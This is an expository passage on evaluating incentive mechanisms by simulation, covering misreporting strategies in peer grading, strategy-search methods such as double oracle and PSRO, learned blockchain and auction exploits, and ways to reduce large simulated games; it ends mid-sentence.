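Data generated from the estimator's own model show the best the estimator can do. Piech and colleagues ran such a test with PG1 and found that it still struggled to estimate reliability from four grades per student. Modelling each grader's reliability helped notably only when students graded more than ten assignments. A good result on such data is weaker evidence than a poor one. *Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures* (2015) confirmed in tests on artificial data that most of the improvement from models of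 this kind comes from correcting bias. On the course's real grades, errors from unreliable graders outweighed errors from bias, and the models did no better than simple baselines.

### Six ways to misreport

Once every student has a signal, the researcher must decide how strategic agents report it. On an eleven-point scale, there are 11¹¹ (about 285 billion) rules that assign one report to each signal, and more if rules can include randomness. Burrell and Schoenebeck chose six rules that students could apply without much calculation, reasoning that students are unlikely to work out optimal misreports.

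Two of them ignore the signal. Under "report all 10s", the student gives every submission the top score. Under "revert to the prior", the student always gives the average true score, μ, rounded to a whole number, which is 7 in the simulated class. Burrell and Schoenebeck include these mainly as robustness checks, but they also represent students who earn the most under output agreement by all giving the same grade. Students may find it harder to agree on a grade when there are many to choose from. Shnayder and colleagues tentatively offer this explanation for why workers coordinated on uninformative answers in one experiment and not in another. If so, the top of the scale and the class average are sensible choices to test, because students could settle on them without talking.

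The other four rules start from the signal.

A student who **hedges** reports (μ + signal)/2, rounded. The formula comes from Bayesian updating by a student who starts with a Beta(μ, 10 − μ) belief about the quality of the work, on a scale from 0 to 1, and treats the signal as ten new observations. The student's average belief is then (μ + signal)/20, which is (μ + signal)/2 on the ten-point scale. The evidence for hedging is Piech and colleagues' finding that graders pulled marks toward the mean. Some of that pull can arise without hedging. In the simulated class, honest graders give a perfect essay about 9.6 on average, because bias can lower the mark but can't raise it.

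**Fix bias.** Each simulated student learns whether they are harsh or generous, but not by how much. At the start of the semester, the student draws a correction β from the distribution of bias sizes. A harsh student adds β to every signal, and a generous one subtracts it. Kulkarni and colleagues found that telling real students about their grading bias improved their later accuracy. The simulated version is cruder, because β has no connection to the size of the student's own bias. On average it reduces the squared bias by about a quarter, but about 30% of students overcorrect so far that they end up more biased.

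Under the **add noise** strategy, the student adds a new draw from Normal(0, 1) to the signal for each submission and rounds the result. This represents a student who suspects a bias but doesn't know its direction, or who guesses without real information whether classmates will mark higher or lower.

**Merge signals.** The student uses only a few points on the scale. Signals of 1 to 3 become 3, signals of 4 to 6 become 6, and signals of 7 to 9 become μ, again rounded. Signals of 0 and 10 stay unchanged. Burrell and Schoenebeck base this strategy on evidence that students under-use some grades, especially low ones above zero. They credit this evidence to Shnayder and Parkes (2016), whose *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment* analyses three million peer assessments from the online course provider edX. Since 62% of submissions in the model deserve 7, 8 or 9, a student using this strategy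 reports 7 for most submissions.

The table shows one harsh student across four submissions, with an assumed correction β of 0.8 and assumed noise draws of −1.2, +0.3, +0.7 and −0.6.

| Rule | Uses the signal | Other knowledge required | Reports for signals 3, 5, 7, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Yes | None | 3, 5, 7, 9 |
| Report all 10s | No | None | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Revert to the prior | No | Class average | 7, 7, 7, 7 |
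| Hedge | Yes | Class average | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Fix bias | Yes | Direction of own bias | 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Add noise | Yes | None | 2, 5, 8, 8 |
| Merge signals | Yes | Class average | 3, 6, 7, 7 |

Several of these rules require the student to know the class average. The simulation supplies it exactly, but real students would have to guess it from earlier assignments. Fix bias requires information that no real dataset contains, so Burrell and Schoenebeck could not test it on the Northwestern grades.

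### Effort, ties and unnatural strategies

The division between rules that ignore the signal and rules that use it also gives a rough model of effort. Students who hedge or merge still have to read the essay, and only the constant rules save that work. Burrell and Schoenebeck's simulation counts only the change in payment when a student switches to all 10s, so the measured gain understates the temptation for anyone who finds grading tedious. A researcher could include the saved effort by subtracting an amount from the payoff of every strategy that uses the signal, as the output-agreement example above did for honest grading. The tipping share then depends heavily on that amount, which the researcher has to estimate or assume.

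In their study of learning populations, Shnayder and colleagues subtract a tiny amount from the payoff of every misreport that uses the signal, and nothing from honest or constant reports. This breaks ties between honesty and those misreports. If honesty and merging two grades have the same payoff, they expect people to be honest, because both require reading the work but honesty takes no strategic thought.

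That choice can determine the result. One of their examples has three grades, and a grader who sees the lowest has a 41% chance that a peer also saw the lowest and a 40% chance that the peer saw the middle one. Under the correlated agreement rule, which gives credit for any pair of grades that occur together more often than chance, honest reporting earns exactly as much as merging the two lower grades. The tiny charge moves the simulated population to honesty, but an equally tiny charge for the effort of deciding between two similar grades would move it to merging. In a real course with this rule, something other than the payments would determine which strategy graders chose, so reporting the simulated honesty as a strength of the rule would be misleading.

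Shnayder and colleagues also leave out permutation strategies, which swap grades, such as calling good work weak and weak work good. They consider these strategies unnatural and note that, under the mechanisms they study, they never earn more than the strategies they keep. With two grades, that leaves honesty and the two constant reports. With three, they keep eight of the 27 possible strategies, all of which preserve the order of the grades: honesty, three constant reports, two that merge neighbouring grades, and two that shift every grade up or down by one.

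Leaving out graders who invert their grades matters for the bonus-and-penalty rule, because inverting becomes the better choice when most of the class does it. A simulation without inverters can't show this. The omission seems acceptable for essays, since students would have to agree to call good work bad, and nothing in the data on graders suggests that they do. It would be harder to defend where the labels are arbitrary, as when workers sort images into "type A" and "type B" and some of them misread the instructions.

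### Opinions finer than the grading scale

All of these rules assume that honesty is easy to define. Burrell and Schoenebeck ensure that it is by rounding the average of a student's looks before the student uses it, so that signals and grades take the same eleven values. The student in the worked example averaged 5.33 over three looks, but the strategies receive only the rounded 5, without the number of looks. Hedging gives the signal and the class average equal weight, which suits a student who has looked once. After three looks, the same Bayesian updating gives (7 + 16)/4 = 5.75, where 7 is the class average and 16 is the sum of the looks, whereas the hedging formula gives (7 + 5)/2 = 6.

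It is unclear whether hedging should count as misreporting. Before rounding, and ignoring the ends of the scale, an honest report based on one look has an expected squared error of about 2.8, compared with about 1.2 for a hedged report. With three looks, the figures are about 1.6 and 0.9. A course that asks students for their best estimate of the true score would have to count the hedger as truthful and the student who reports the raw signal as careless. The model defines truthful reporting as passing on the signal, so it counts the hedger as untruthful.

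Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, show that the definition can also change the conclusion of an incentive analysis. In their model, a grader's impression of an essay is a real number, but the grader can report only "high" or "low". The teacher announces a threshold, and graders whose impression exceeds it are supposed to report "high". In their main example, an impression is the sum of two draws from a standard normal distribution, one shared by all graders of the essay and one private to each grader.

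Suppose the teacher sets the threshold at 0.1 and pays by output agreement. A grader whose impression is 0.11 does better by reporting "low". Half of an impression, on average, comes from the shared part, so this grader's best guess of a peer's impression is 0.055, below the threshold, and the peer will report "high" with probability 0.48. Under the usual analysis, in which graders see only "high" or "low", honesty would be an equilibrium, because a grader who saw "high" would expect a peer to agree 64% of the time and one who saw "low" would expect agreement 69% of the time.

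The same holds for every impression between 0.1 and 0.2, because half of it is less than 0.1. If those graders all switch, the effective threshold becomes 0.2, and then graders with impressions between 0.2 and 0.4 have the same reason to switch. Frongillo and colleagues assume a slower drift, in which only the graders with the most to gain switch each time, but everyone still ends up reporting "low". A threshold below zero drifts toward everyone reporting "high". Only a threshold of exactly zero is an equilibrium, and any small error pushes the class away from it.

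In Shnayder and colleagues' simulations of output agreement with matching signals and reports, the class settled on honesty from a small region of starting populations in some settings. With real-valued impressions, that region shrinks to a single point. The bonus-and-penalty rule does better, since it often has a stable threshold and its uninformative equilibria are unstable under some conditions. But in many cases it has only one stable threshold, which depends on how graders' impressions are distributed, so a teacher can't get a stricter standard by announcing one.

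Frongillo and colleagues propose a partial remedy. They would ask for a finer report than the course needs, such as low, medium or high, reward it using the correlated agreement rule, and then convert the answers to two grades. In their normal-distribution example, this makes more thresholds stable than asking for two grades directly.

A simulation can include these effects by keeping each grader's impression unrounded, defining which grade counts as an honest report of it, and adding a strategy in which graders near a boundary report the neighbouring grade. Rounding the impression first, as Burrell and Schoenebeck do, makes honesty unambiguous but removes the graders who are closest to misreporting.

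### Leaving out too much and putting in too much

A researcher who picks strategies by hand can omit one that people would use or include one that nobody would. An omission makes the mechanism look safer than it is, without producing a strange result. Shnayder and colleagues show this by simulating a world with three grades, testing honesty alongside two misreports at a time. Under the multi-task payment rules, a large set of starting populations ended up honest when the misreports were merging the lower two grades and merging the upper two. That set was smaller when the misreports were shifting every grade up or down by one, although the graders and payment rules were the same. In a later comparison, they could simulate only five strategies for one of the slower rules, and they warn that this favours it.

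Burrell and Schoenebeck acknowledge a gap in their six strategies. Students might agree to grade on something easy to observe, such as typing errors or the quality of the introduction. Their reports would then agree closely but reflect the essay's overall quality poorly. The model can't represent this because the true score is the only thing about an essay that affects two graders in the same way. Adding the strategy would require a second signal for each essay, which graders could obtain more quickly than the first and would agree on more closely. Shnayder and Parkes have examined coordination on low-information signals in the edX data. Researchers can detect omissions by adding strategies and checking whether the ranking of mechanisms changes, and automated search can propose strategies they would not have thought of.

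An absurd strategy distorts results more visibly, and it can make a mechanism look either weaker or stronger than it is. Including students who report all 10s can make a mechanism look fragile because the simulation then covers implausible classes in which 90 of 100 students do it. The sign of this distortion is a large gain that appears only for one strategy and only at the highest shares of misreporters. A strategy that always loses makes a mechanism look stronger. Adding noise to reports brought no gain under any of the payment rules tested, so including it improves every rule's average score without giving a designer any information about the misreports that might tempt students.

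Adding a strategy that earns nothing can still change a summary result that depends on where populations start. Shnayder and colleagues draw their starting mixes evenly from all possible mixes of the listed strategies. Adding five harmless strategies to a list of three would therefore lower the average honest share of the starting population from one-third to one-eighth. If a study reports results for each strategy separately, readers can set aside the strategies they find implausible, but they can't correct in the same way for a strategy the researcher never ran.

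## Searching for strategies the designer did not think of

A hand-written list of strategies can leave out a profitable misreport, and search algorithms can extend the list. The researcher supplies the rules and the actions open to each participant, and the algorithm looks for a strategy that earns more than those already listed. A profitable misreport found this way shows that the mechanism can be manipulated within the model, because anyone can rerun the simulation and check the gain. A search that finds none is much weaker evidence that the mechanism withstands manipulation.

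### What a fixed list can hide

Regret computed from a list of strategies is the most a participant could gain by switching to a strategy on the list. The true regret, over every strategy the rules allow, is at least as large. Adding strategies to the list doesn't always bring the predicted behaviour closer to a true equilibrium, as Wellman and colleagues show with a two-player game that Jordan and colleagues devised. Each entry below is the payoff to a player using the row strategy against an opponent using the column strategy.

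| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strategy 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Strategy 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Strategy 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

Suppose a researcher adds the strategies in numerical order. With only strategy 1 on the list, both players use it and earn 1. A player who switched to strategy 4 would earn 4, so the true regret is 3. With strategies 1 and 2, both players use 2 and earn 2, but switching to strategy 4 would earn 6, so the regret is 4. With the first three, both earn 3, but switching to strategy 4 would earn 8, so the regret is 5. Once the list includes strategy 4, both players use it, neither can gain by switching, and the regret falls to 0.

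The researcher would not see any of this before the last step. At each stage the best choice on the list is an equilibrium of the listed game, so the regret computed from the list is always 0. Payoffs also rise from 1 to 2 to 3, which looks like progress.

### Double oracle

The order matters less if each new strategy is a reply to the current prediction. The double oracle algorithm is built on this idea. In *Policy Space Response Oracles*, Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues trace the algorithm to work on planning by McMahan and colleagues in 2003. An oracle here is a procedure that returns a best response, and the original version had one for each of two players.

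1. Start with a short list of strategies for each player.
2. Calculate the payoffs for every combination of listed strategies.
3. Find an equilibrium of the game in which players may use only the listed strategies. It may be a mixture, such as strategy A 70% of the time and strategy B 30% of the time.
4. For each player, find the best response to the others' equilibrium strategies, out of everything that the full game allows.
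5. If no player gains from their best response, stop. Otherwise, add the new strategies to the list and return to step 2.

In the four-strategy game, a search that starts from strategy 1 compares the payoffs of all four strategies against it and adds strategy 4. Both players then use strategy 4, which is the best response to itself, so the search stops without adding strategy 2 or 3. When double oracle stops in this way, it has found an equilibrium of the full game. It always finds one if the number of strategies is finite, but in the worst case it has to add every strategy first.

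Step 4 is the hard part, and its difficulty depends on the payment rule. An eleven-point grading scale allows far too many reporting rules to check one by one. But under output agreement, the payment for an essay depends only on the reports on that essay, so the search can find the best report for each signal separately by computing 11 × 11 = 121 expected payments.

In the two-state example, a grader sees 0 or 1 and reports 0 or 1, so finding the best response takes only four match probabilities. Suppose 35% of the other graders always report 1 and the rest are honest. A grader who sees a 0 matches a peer with probability 0.47 by reporting 0 and 0.53 by reporting 1. A grader who sees a 1 matches with probability 0.85 by reporting 1. The best response is therefore to always report 1. If the rule estimates each grader's bias from all of their reports, the best report can't be found separately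 for each essay, because it depends on what the grader reported on the others.

Even an exact search can miss an equilibrium. In the same example, honesty is the best response to an entirely honest class, so a double oracle search that starts from honesty stops at once and returns the honest equilibrium. A search that starts from "always say 1" also stops at once, in the uninformative equilibrium. Neither run finds the other equilibrium or the tipping share of 31% between them. To find those, a researcher has to compute best responses to populations that are not in equilibrium, such as classes with 10%, 20% and 30% misreporters.

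### Training the response

Many mechanisms run for several rounds and have far too many strategies to compute an exact best response. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, keep the double oracle loop but estimate payoffs by simulation, search approximately for a best response, and allow the new strategy to respond to a population other than the current equilibrium.

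The approximate search is usually reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts toward those that earn higher payoffs. In each training round, PSRO draws the other players' strategies from a target mix. Those strategies stay fixed while the learner trains, so it doesn't have to adapt to changing opponents. When training ends, PSRO freezes the learned strategy, adds it to the list, simulates it against the others and computes a new target mix.

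The choice of target can determine what the search finds. Under output agreement, a learner that trains against an honest class will learn to be honest, but one that trains against a class in which half the graders always say 1 will learn to always say 1, because half is above the tipping share. Lanctot and colleagues argued that training only against the current equilibrium produces strategies that are too specialised. One of their alternatives gives every strategy found so far at least a minimum probability in the target. In one simple auction game, Jordan and colleagues found that even adding random strategies could speed up the search substantially compared with responding to the equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues report that nobody yet knows which target suits a given game best. When PSRO stops finding improvements, the cause may be its target, and a researcher can check by repeating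 the search with a different one.

### A strategy bred for a double auction

Researchers were automating the search for strategies well before PSRO. In *A Novel Method for Automatic Strategy Acquisition in N-player Non-zero-sum Games*, Phelps, Marcinkiewicz and Parsons (2006) studied a double auction in which buyers and sellers both submit offers and all trades take place at a single price. Their simulated market had twelve traders and three known strategies. Truth-tellers offered what the good was worth to them. Roth-Erev traders learned from past profits how far their offers should depart from that value. Gjerstad-Dickhaut traders used the market's history to estimate which offers others would accept.

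Phelps and colleagues then modelled a population in which traders gradually switch to strategies that earn more than average. From 94% of starting populations, every trader ended up using the Gjerstad-Dickhaut strategy. These starting populations are that outcome's basin of attraction. The result was sensitive to small changes in payoffs: raising Roth-Erev's by 5% and cutting the others' by 2.5% gave Roth-Erev a basin of 61%. This suggested to them that a modest improvement to Roth-Erev could attract much of the market, so they searched for one.

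Their search used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly recombines the more successful ones. Each candidate was a 50-bit string encoding a learning method, the number and size of its possible markups, and a few other settings. A candidate's score was the size of its basin in competition with the three known strategies. The search ran 100 candidates through 32 generations and took about 1,800 hours of processor time.

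The winning strategy was simple, with only six possible markups, all small. Phelps and colleagues simulated 10,000 auctions for each of the 455 ways to divide twelve traders among the four strategies. The share of starting populations that converged on the Gjerstad-Dickhaut strategy fell from 94% to 3%. Nearly all the others ended as a mix of about two-thirds new strategy and one-third truth-telling.

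Phelps and colleagues suspect that the strategy exploits a quirk of their simulator. The simulator may have drawn traders' valuations in a way that made the gaps between neighbouring traders too predictable, so a trader near the market price could safely shade an offer by a small amount. Early checks supported this, because the strategy's success was highly sensitive to how the valuations were drawn. The original 94% was clearly a product of the short list, but the new strategy isn't good evidence of a flaw in real double auctions, because a search can also exploit the simulator's mistakes.

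### Learned attacks on blockchain rewards

Bitcoin miners use computing power to compete to add blocks of transactions to a shared chain, and they earn a reward for each block that stays in it. They are supposed to publish a block as soon as they find it. In selfish mining, a miner keeps new blocks secret and releases them when doing so makes other miners' published blocks worthless. *Near-Tight Theoretical Bounds for Incentive Compatibility in Bitcoin Mining* (2026) describes how researchers expanded the set of known strategies. Eyal and Sirer showed that selfish mining can be profitable for a miner with less than half the computing power. Nayak and colleagues added a family of "stubborn" variants, and Sapirshtein and colleagues then computed optimal strategies numerically.

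That computation requires every other miner to behave in a known, fixed way. *SquirRL* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) used deep reinforcement learning, which represents the strategy as a neural network, to study cases that the computation can't handle. The method was first tested on the solved case. The simulated miner could abandon its secret blocks, publish enough to overtake the public chain, publish enough to tie with it, or wait. With ties split evenly, the learner mined honestly when it had less than 25% of the computing power and selfishly when it had more, as in the known solution. Above 25%, its share of the rewards was within 1% of the optimum. Passing such a test gives some reason to take the method seriously when it later fails to find an attack.

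Hou and colleagues then added competitors. When one selfish miner used the strategy that is optimal against honest miners, a learner found a better reply than copying it, so it is not an equilibrium for both to use that strategy. They note that if their simulation had allowed only honest mining and the known strategy, they might have wrongly concluded that it was an equilibrium. With three learners, none did better than honest mining, even though the training temporarily gave a bonus for withholding blocks. They describe this last result as suggestive, not as proof.

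In an early version of the simulation with several selfish miners, a learner with 20% of the computing power earned less than an honest miner. This should not happen, because a selfish miner can always copy an honest one. The simulator made selfish miners act after honest ones. This is a standard worst-case assumption in security research, but it can put an attacker at a disadvantage when there are several. The anomaly disappeared when Hou and colleagues changed the timing.

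Their new attack targeted a simplified version of Casper FFG, a voting system then planned for Ethereum. Participants put down deposits and vote on checkpoints, which are blocks at regular intervals along the chain. A checkpoint wins with more than two-thirds of the votes, and anyone who voted for a losing rival forfeits part of their deposit. If there are two rival checkpoints, participants should vote for the one on the longer chain. An earlier proof had shown that honest voting is an equilibrium for anyone with less than a third of the votes.

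The learned attack combines voting with selfish mining. The attacker secretly mines far enough ahead to hold two checkpoints. When honest miners publish their own checkpoint, the attacker releases the first secret one, which starts a rival vote. The attacker waits until the honest checkpoint has nearly a third of the votes, then releases the second, which makes the attacker's chain longer. The remaining voters follow the rule and back the attacker's checkpoint, and the honest voters who voted early lose money.

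The attacker's share of the voting rewards rose by up to 30% over honest play. Because this is a share, some of the gain comes from other people's losses. The earlier proof still holds because it covers only deviations in voting, and the voting system on its own isn't open to this attack. But no hand-written list of voting strategies would have included the attack, because it also needs an action from the mining system.

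Later researchers extended the approach to blockchains that choose block producers by deposit instead of computing power. *Survey on Strategic Mining in Blockchain* (2025) describes an analogous attack on these blockchains, called selfish proposing. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) credits deep reinforcement learning with finding profitable selfish mining strategies in realistic settings that traditional methods alone could not have handled.

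### Bidders who adapt to a rule change

Learned behaviour can also reverse a comparison between two versions of a mechanism. d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown (2024), in *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, examined clock auctions, which governments use to sell radio licences. The auctioneer announces prices, bidders state how many licences of each type they want, and prices rise wherever demand exceeds supply. If several bidders ask to give up licences of the same type, granting every request could leave some unsold, so the auctioneer processes requests in random order until demand equals supply. The paper compares a rule that processes each bidder's whole request at once with one that processes a single licence at a time.

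d'Eon and colleagues simulated two bidders who could switch from an expensive type of licence to a cheaper one. They didn't use the double oracle loop; all the bidders learned at the same time. Across 25 sets of bidder valuations, two rules, two learning algorithms and ten repetitions, they made 1,000 runs. They discarded 24 because the bidders could still gain too much by deviating. Of the other 976, 904 ended in an exact equilibrium.

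Under the licence-by-licence rule, a bidder who tries to switch may give up only one licence, which isn't enough to qualify for the one they want. The learned bidders avoided switching at the same time. The auctions could then last longer, and revenue could be higher than under the other rule when bidders were sufficiently unsure of each other's valuations. Hand-written "straightforward" bidders, who always request whatever is most profitable at current prices, made the licence-by-licence rule look worse for revenue, because they behaved the same way under both rules and often left a licence unsold under this one.

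The result did not hold in a larger auction with three bidders and one more licence, where the learned bidders produced higher revenue under the bidder-by-bidder rule. d'Eon and colleagues could complete their equilibrium check within an hour for only 46 of the 100 runs with their better algorithm, although all 46 were at or near an equilibrium. Their study is therefore strong evidence against assuming that bidders bid straightforwardly, but weaker evidence about which rule a government should choose.

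### When the search is too weak

A weak search can greatly underestimate how much bidders could gain by lying. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined auction rules that neural networks had learned, which were meant to raise revenue while leaving bidders little to gain from lying. The designers had estimated regret, the most a bidder could gain by lying, by starting from random false bids and adjusting each one in small steps to increase the bidder's profit. The number of starting points per bidder ranged from 1,000 for a system called RegretNet to one for RegretFormer.

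In auctions with three bidders and ten items, each worth between 0 and 1 to a bidder, RegretFormer's original search found a regret of 0.005, but a better search found 0.366. RegretFormer had also appeared to raise more revenue than its rivals (6.18 against about 5.5), but that figure assumes honest bids, and the higher regret gives bidders good reason to bid dishonestly. RegretNet's regret was 0.0016 under both searches.

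In another check, which needs little computation, You and colleagues let a bidder lie about one item at a time, trying 1,000 possible bids for each. The largest gain is a lower bound on the true regret, since the bidder could achieve it. For a third system, ALGnet, this bound was 0.0022, above the 0.0016 that the original search had found, so that search had missed gains available from lying about a single item. The better search starts from these one-item lies. With five bidders, it took 1.2 hours to reach an estimate that the random-start method needed 217 hours to match.

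In a small enough game, a search can cover every strategy. *Reimbursement as a Revenue Instrument in Costly Clock Auctions* (2026) restricts prices to a fixed grid and computes exactly what a bidder could gain by switching to any other strategy, so a gain of zero rules out an exploit within the model. For larger games, Bighashdel and colleagues use the term "resource-bounded" equilibrium, which means only that a search with a given amount of computing found no profitable deviation. A researcher who reports that a mechanism survived a search should state how long the search ran and which known exploits it rediscovered.

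### Strategies that people could use

Real participants may be unable to carry out a strategy that a learning algorithm finds. d'Eon and colleagues warn that simulated bidders who train together can reach equilibria that rely on perfect coordination, which real bidders in a spectrum auction could probably achieve only through illegal collusion. Learned bidders can also make threats that no company would carry out, such as bidding prices up to ruinous levels to punish a rival. To discourage brittle coordination, the researchers made the simulated opponents act at random 1% of the time during training. They also suggest limiting bidders to simple rules of thumb with a few departures allowed, which would keep the results closer to what a person could plan.

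Peer grading needs similar caution, but complexity alone is not a reason to dismiss a learned strategy. A student who would never work out an elaborate misreport might still use a classmate's spreadsheet that calculates one.

Language models may make the strategies easier to judge. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reinforcement learning step in PSRO with a language model that writes each new strategy as a commented program. The model receives the rules of the game and either the code of the opposing strategies or a summary of it. In some versions, it then revises its program based on the score. A designer can read the program and judge whether a participant would think of the strategy, which is rarely possible with a neural network.

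Hennes and colleagues tested the method with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, on repeated rock-paper-scissors and a small form of poker. In rock-paper-scissors, they ran 20 rounds of PSRO and played the resulting strategies against 43 existing programs in matches of 1,000 throws. The least exploitable version lost to its toughest opponent by about 25 points, while standard PSRO with reinforcement learning lost by 423. Some earlier methods still had better overall scores. Neither game is a mechanism in which players can report information truthfully or falsely, so how well the method finds misreports is an open question.

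Language models can also act as the participants. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) does this for rules that assign students to schools. The Boston mechanism fills places first with students who ranked the school first, so a student who aims too high can lose a safe second choice. When the simulated students knew everyone's preferences and the number of places, they often misreported their own preferences and got better matches by doing so. Under EADA, a more complicated rule that gives up some protection against misreporting in return for better placements, their misreports often left them worse off, even when a profitable misreport should have existed. The study did not establish whether the agents had misunderstood the rule or overthought their replies. Either way, a designer who relied on these agents to find exploits would have underestimated how open EADA is to manipulation.

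## Covering the mixes of strategies and deciding how many runs to make

Each new strategy can be combined with all the others, so the number of possible mixes grows much faster than the number of strategies. Few studies can simulate them all. A researcher has to choose which mixes to run, decide what the results imply about the rest, and run each mix enough times that chance doesn't determine the result.

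### Counting the profiles

A class of 100 interchangeable students can be drawn as a row of 100 dots, with six bars dividing the row into seven groups, one per strategy. Each choice of positions for the six bars among the 106 symbols gives a different profile. With n participants and k strategies, there are C(n + k − 1, n) profiles, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If each of the 100 students can report honestly or use any of the six misreports in Burrell and Schoenebeck's list, the class has C(106, 100) = 1,705,904,746 profiles.

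At 100 runs per profile and a hundredth of a second per run, one processor would need about 54 years to simulate every profile. An eighth strategy would raise the number of profiles to about 26 billion. These counts apply only if diligent and careless students choose among strategies in the same way. With seven strategies, varying the choices of 50 diligent and 50 careless students separately gives about 10¹⁵ profiles.

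Burrell and Schoenebeck simulated 54 populations, each combining honest students with a single type of misreporter. The number of misreporters ran from 10 to 90 in steps of ten. Allowing any mix of the seven strategies, still in steps of ten, would have required 8,008 populations.

A design like this tests each kind of misreporting separately, so it can't show how they add up. In the two-state essay example under output agreement, always saying 1 earns more than honesty once about 31% of the other graders do it. Some graders might instead be half-honest, reporting every 1 they see but also turning half of their 0s into 1s. If 20% of a class always say 1 and the rest are honest, honesty earns 0.07 more than always saying 1. If 30% are half-honest and the rest are honest, it earns 0.10 more. If the class has both groups, the reports are as inflated as if 35% always said 1, and always saying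 1 earns 0.03 more than honesty.

The design also covers few of the switches that a student could make. In each population, Burrell and Schoenebeck measured what an honest student would gain by joining the misreporters already present. That student could instead adopt one of the five other misreports, and a misreporter could become honest or change to one of those five. The full regret of the profile depends on all 12 switches. In a class of 70 honest students and 30 hedgers, for example, an honest student might gain nothing by hedging but a lot by giving everybody a 10. The design also omits populations with fewer than 10% misreporters, where a misreport that benefits the first few students who try it would show up.

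### Payoff tables and lone deviations

A table with one row per profile stores the results compactly. Each row gives the number of participants using each strategy and the average payment to each strategy in use. Wellman and colleagues call this a heuristic payoff table. The table below covers every profile for a class of three graders in the two-state example, under output agreement, when each grader's peer is equally likely to be either of the other two. It has ten rows because it records only how many graders use each strategy. Listing the graders by name would give 27.

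| Number truthful | Number always 1 | Number always 0 | Truthful earns | Always 1 earns | Always 0 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.750 | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.650 | 0.550 | – |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.600 | – | 0.450 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.550 | 0.775 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.275 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.450 | – | 0.725 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | – | 1.000 | – |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | – | 0.500 | 0.000 |
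| 0 | 1 | 2 | – | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | – | – | 1.000 |

A researcher needs only part of the table to check whether a profile is an equilibrium. For the all-honest class, that part is the first row and the two rows that one grader's switch could lead to. The switcher would earn 0.55 or 0.45 instead of 0.75, so honesty is an equilibrium whatever the other seven rows contain. In a class of 100 with seven strategies, checking the all-honest profile requires payoffs for seven profiles, and checking a profile that uses all seven strategies requires 43. Ruling a profile out can take less, because one profitable switch is enough. With one honest grader and two who always say 1, the honest grader earns 0.55 and would earn 1 by switching.

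Finding a profile worth checking is harder. *Searching for Approximate Equilibria in Empirical Games* (Jordan, Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2008) proposes a search that records, for each simulated profile, the largest gain found so far when one player changes strategy alone. At each step, it takes the profile with the smallest such gain and simulates an untried switch from it. Once it has tried every switch from a profile, the largest gain recorded is that profile's regret.

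The saving depends on the game. Jordan and colleagues ran the search on games with five players, ten strategies each and random payoffs. When a game had an equilibrium without randomised strategies, the search had to simulate 37% of all profiles on average to confirm one. It needed 0.15% in congestion games, where the payoff from using a facility depends on how many others use it. Payment rules have plenty of structure, so they are probably closer to congestion games, but a researcher can't be sure of that beforehand.

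Leaving out a single profile can also prevent a researcher from finding the equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues describe a game with three players and three strategies, A, B and C, in which a researcher has simulated every profile except the one where each player uses a different strategy. When players may use only A and B, everyone using A is an equilibrium, but C is a better reply. With only B and C, everyone using B is an equilibrium, but A is a better reply. With only A and C, everyone using C is an equilibrium, but B is a better reply. The true equilibrium mixes all three strategies, and finding it requires the missing profile.

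### Predicting the profiles that nobody ran

A researcher can fill in the missing rows by fitting a regression to the simulated profiles and using it to predict payments in the others. This is easy under output agreement, because an honest grader's expected payment is 0.75 − 0.20a − 0.30b when a fraction a of the other graders always reports 1 and a fraction b always reports 0. Three well-chosen profiles are enough to determine this formula. But if a rule divides each reward by how often the class gave that report, as the peer truth serum can, payments follow a curve and a straight-line fit will be wrong.

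Wellman and colleagues give a small example of the error that can result from estimating a strategy's payoff by averaging the payoffs of two others. In a series of auctions with three bidders, where both opponents offered 30% of an item's value, the third bidder earned 51.5 on average by offering 30% and 44.2 by offering 50%. Averaging the two figures predicts 47.9 for an offer of 40%, but the simulated figure was 50.5.

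Wiedenbeck and Wellman got worse results with linear regression in *Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction* (2012). They sampled random profiles from games with 12 agents and six strategies, then predicted what a lone deviator would earn when all the others played a single strategy. The equilibria they computed from these predictions had about ten times the regret of equilibria computed from direct simulation. Payoffs in these games were not linear, and random samples rarely include the profiles they needed to predict, in which nearly everyone plays the same strategy. More flexible models can do better. *Learning Deviation Payoffs in Simulation-Based Games* (Sokota, Ho and Wiedenbeck, 2019) trains neural networks to predict what each strategy would earn against any mixture, using data on a tiny fraction of a game's outcomes.

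### Letting four players stand for a hundred

Player reduction replaces a large class with a game among a few players, each of whom stands for many students. Each simulation still has 100 students, but the researcher runs only the strategy profiles that the small game needs.

An early version is hierarchical reduction, from Wellman, Reeves and colleagues, in *Approximate Strategic Reasoning through Hierarchical Reduction of Large Symmetric Games*. Each player in the reduced game controls an equal bloc of students who act together. In an equilibrium, no student can gain by switching strategy alone, but here a whole bloc switches at once. Suppose two players each control 50 graders under output agreement. If both blocs are honest, everyone earns 0.75. If one bloc changes to always saying 1, each of its members has 49 allies among the other 99 graders and earns 0.77. Honesty therefore looks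 unstable in the reduced game, even though a student who switched alone would lose 0.20.

Wiedenbeck and Wellman's deviation-preserving reduction fixes this. When the researcher calculates a player's payment, that player represents one student, and the other players each represent an equal share of the rest of the class. With four players and a class of 100, each of the other three represents 33 students.

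Take the reduced profile in which two players are honest, one hedges and one reports all 10s. The researcher gets the three payments from three different simulated classes:

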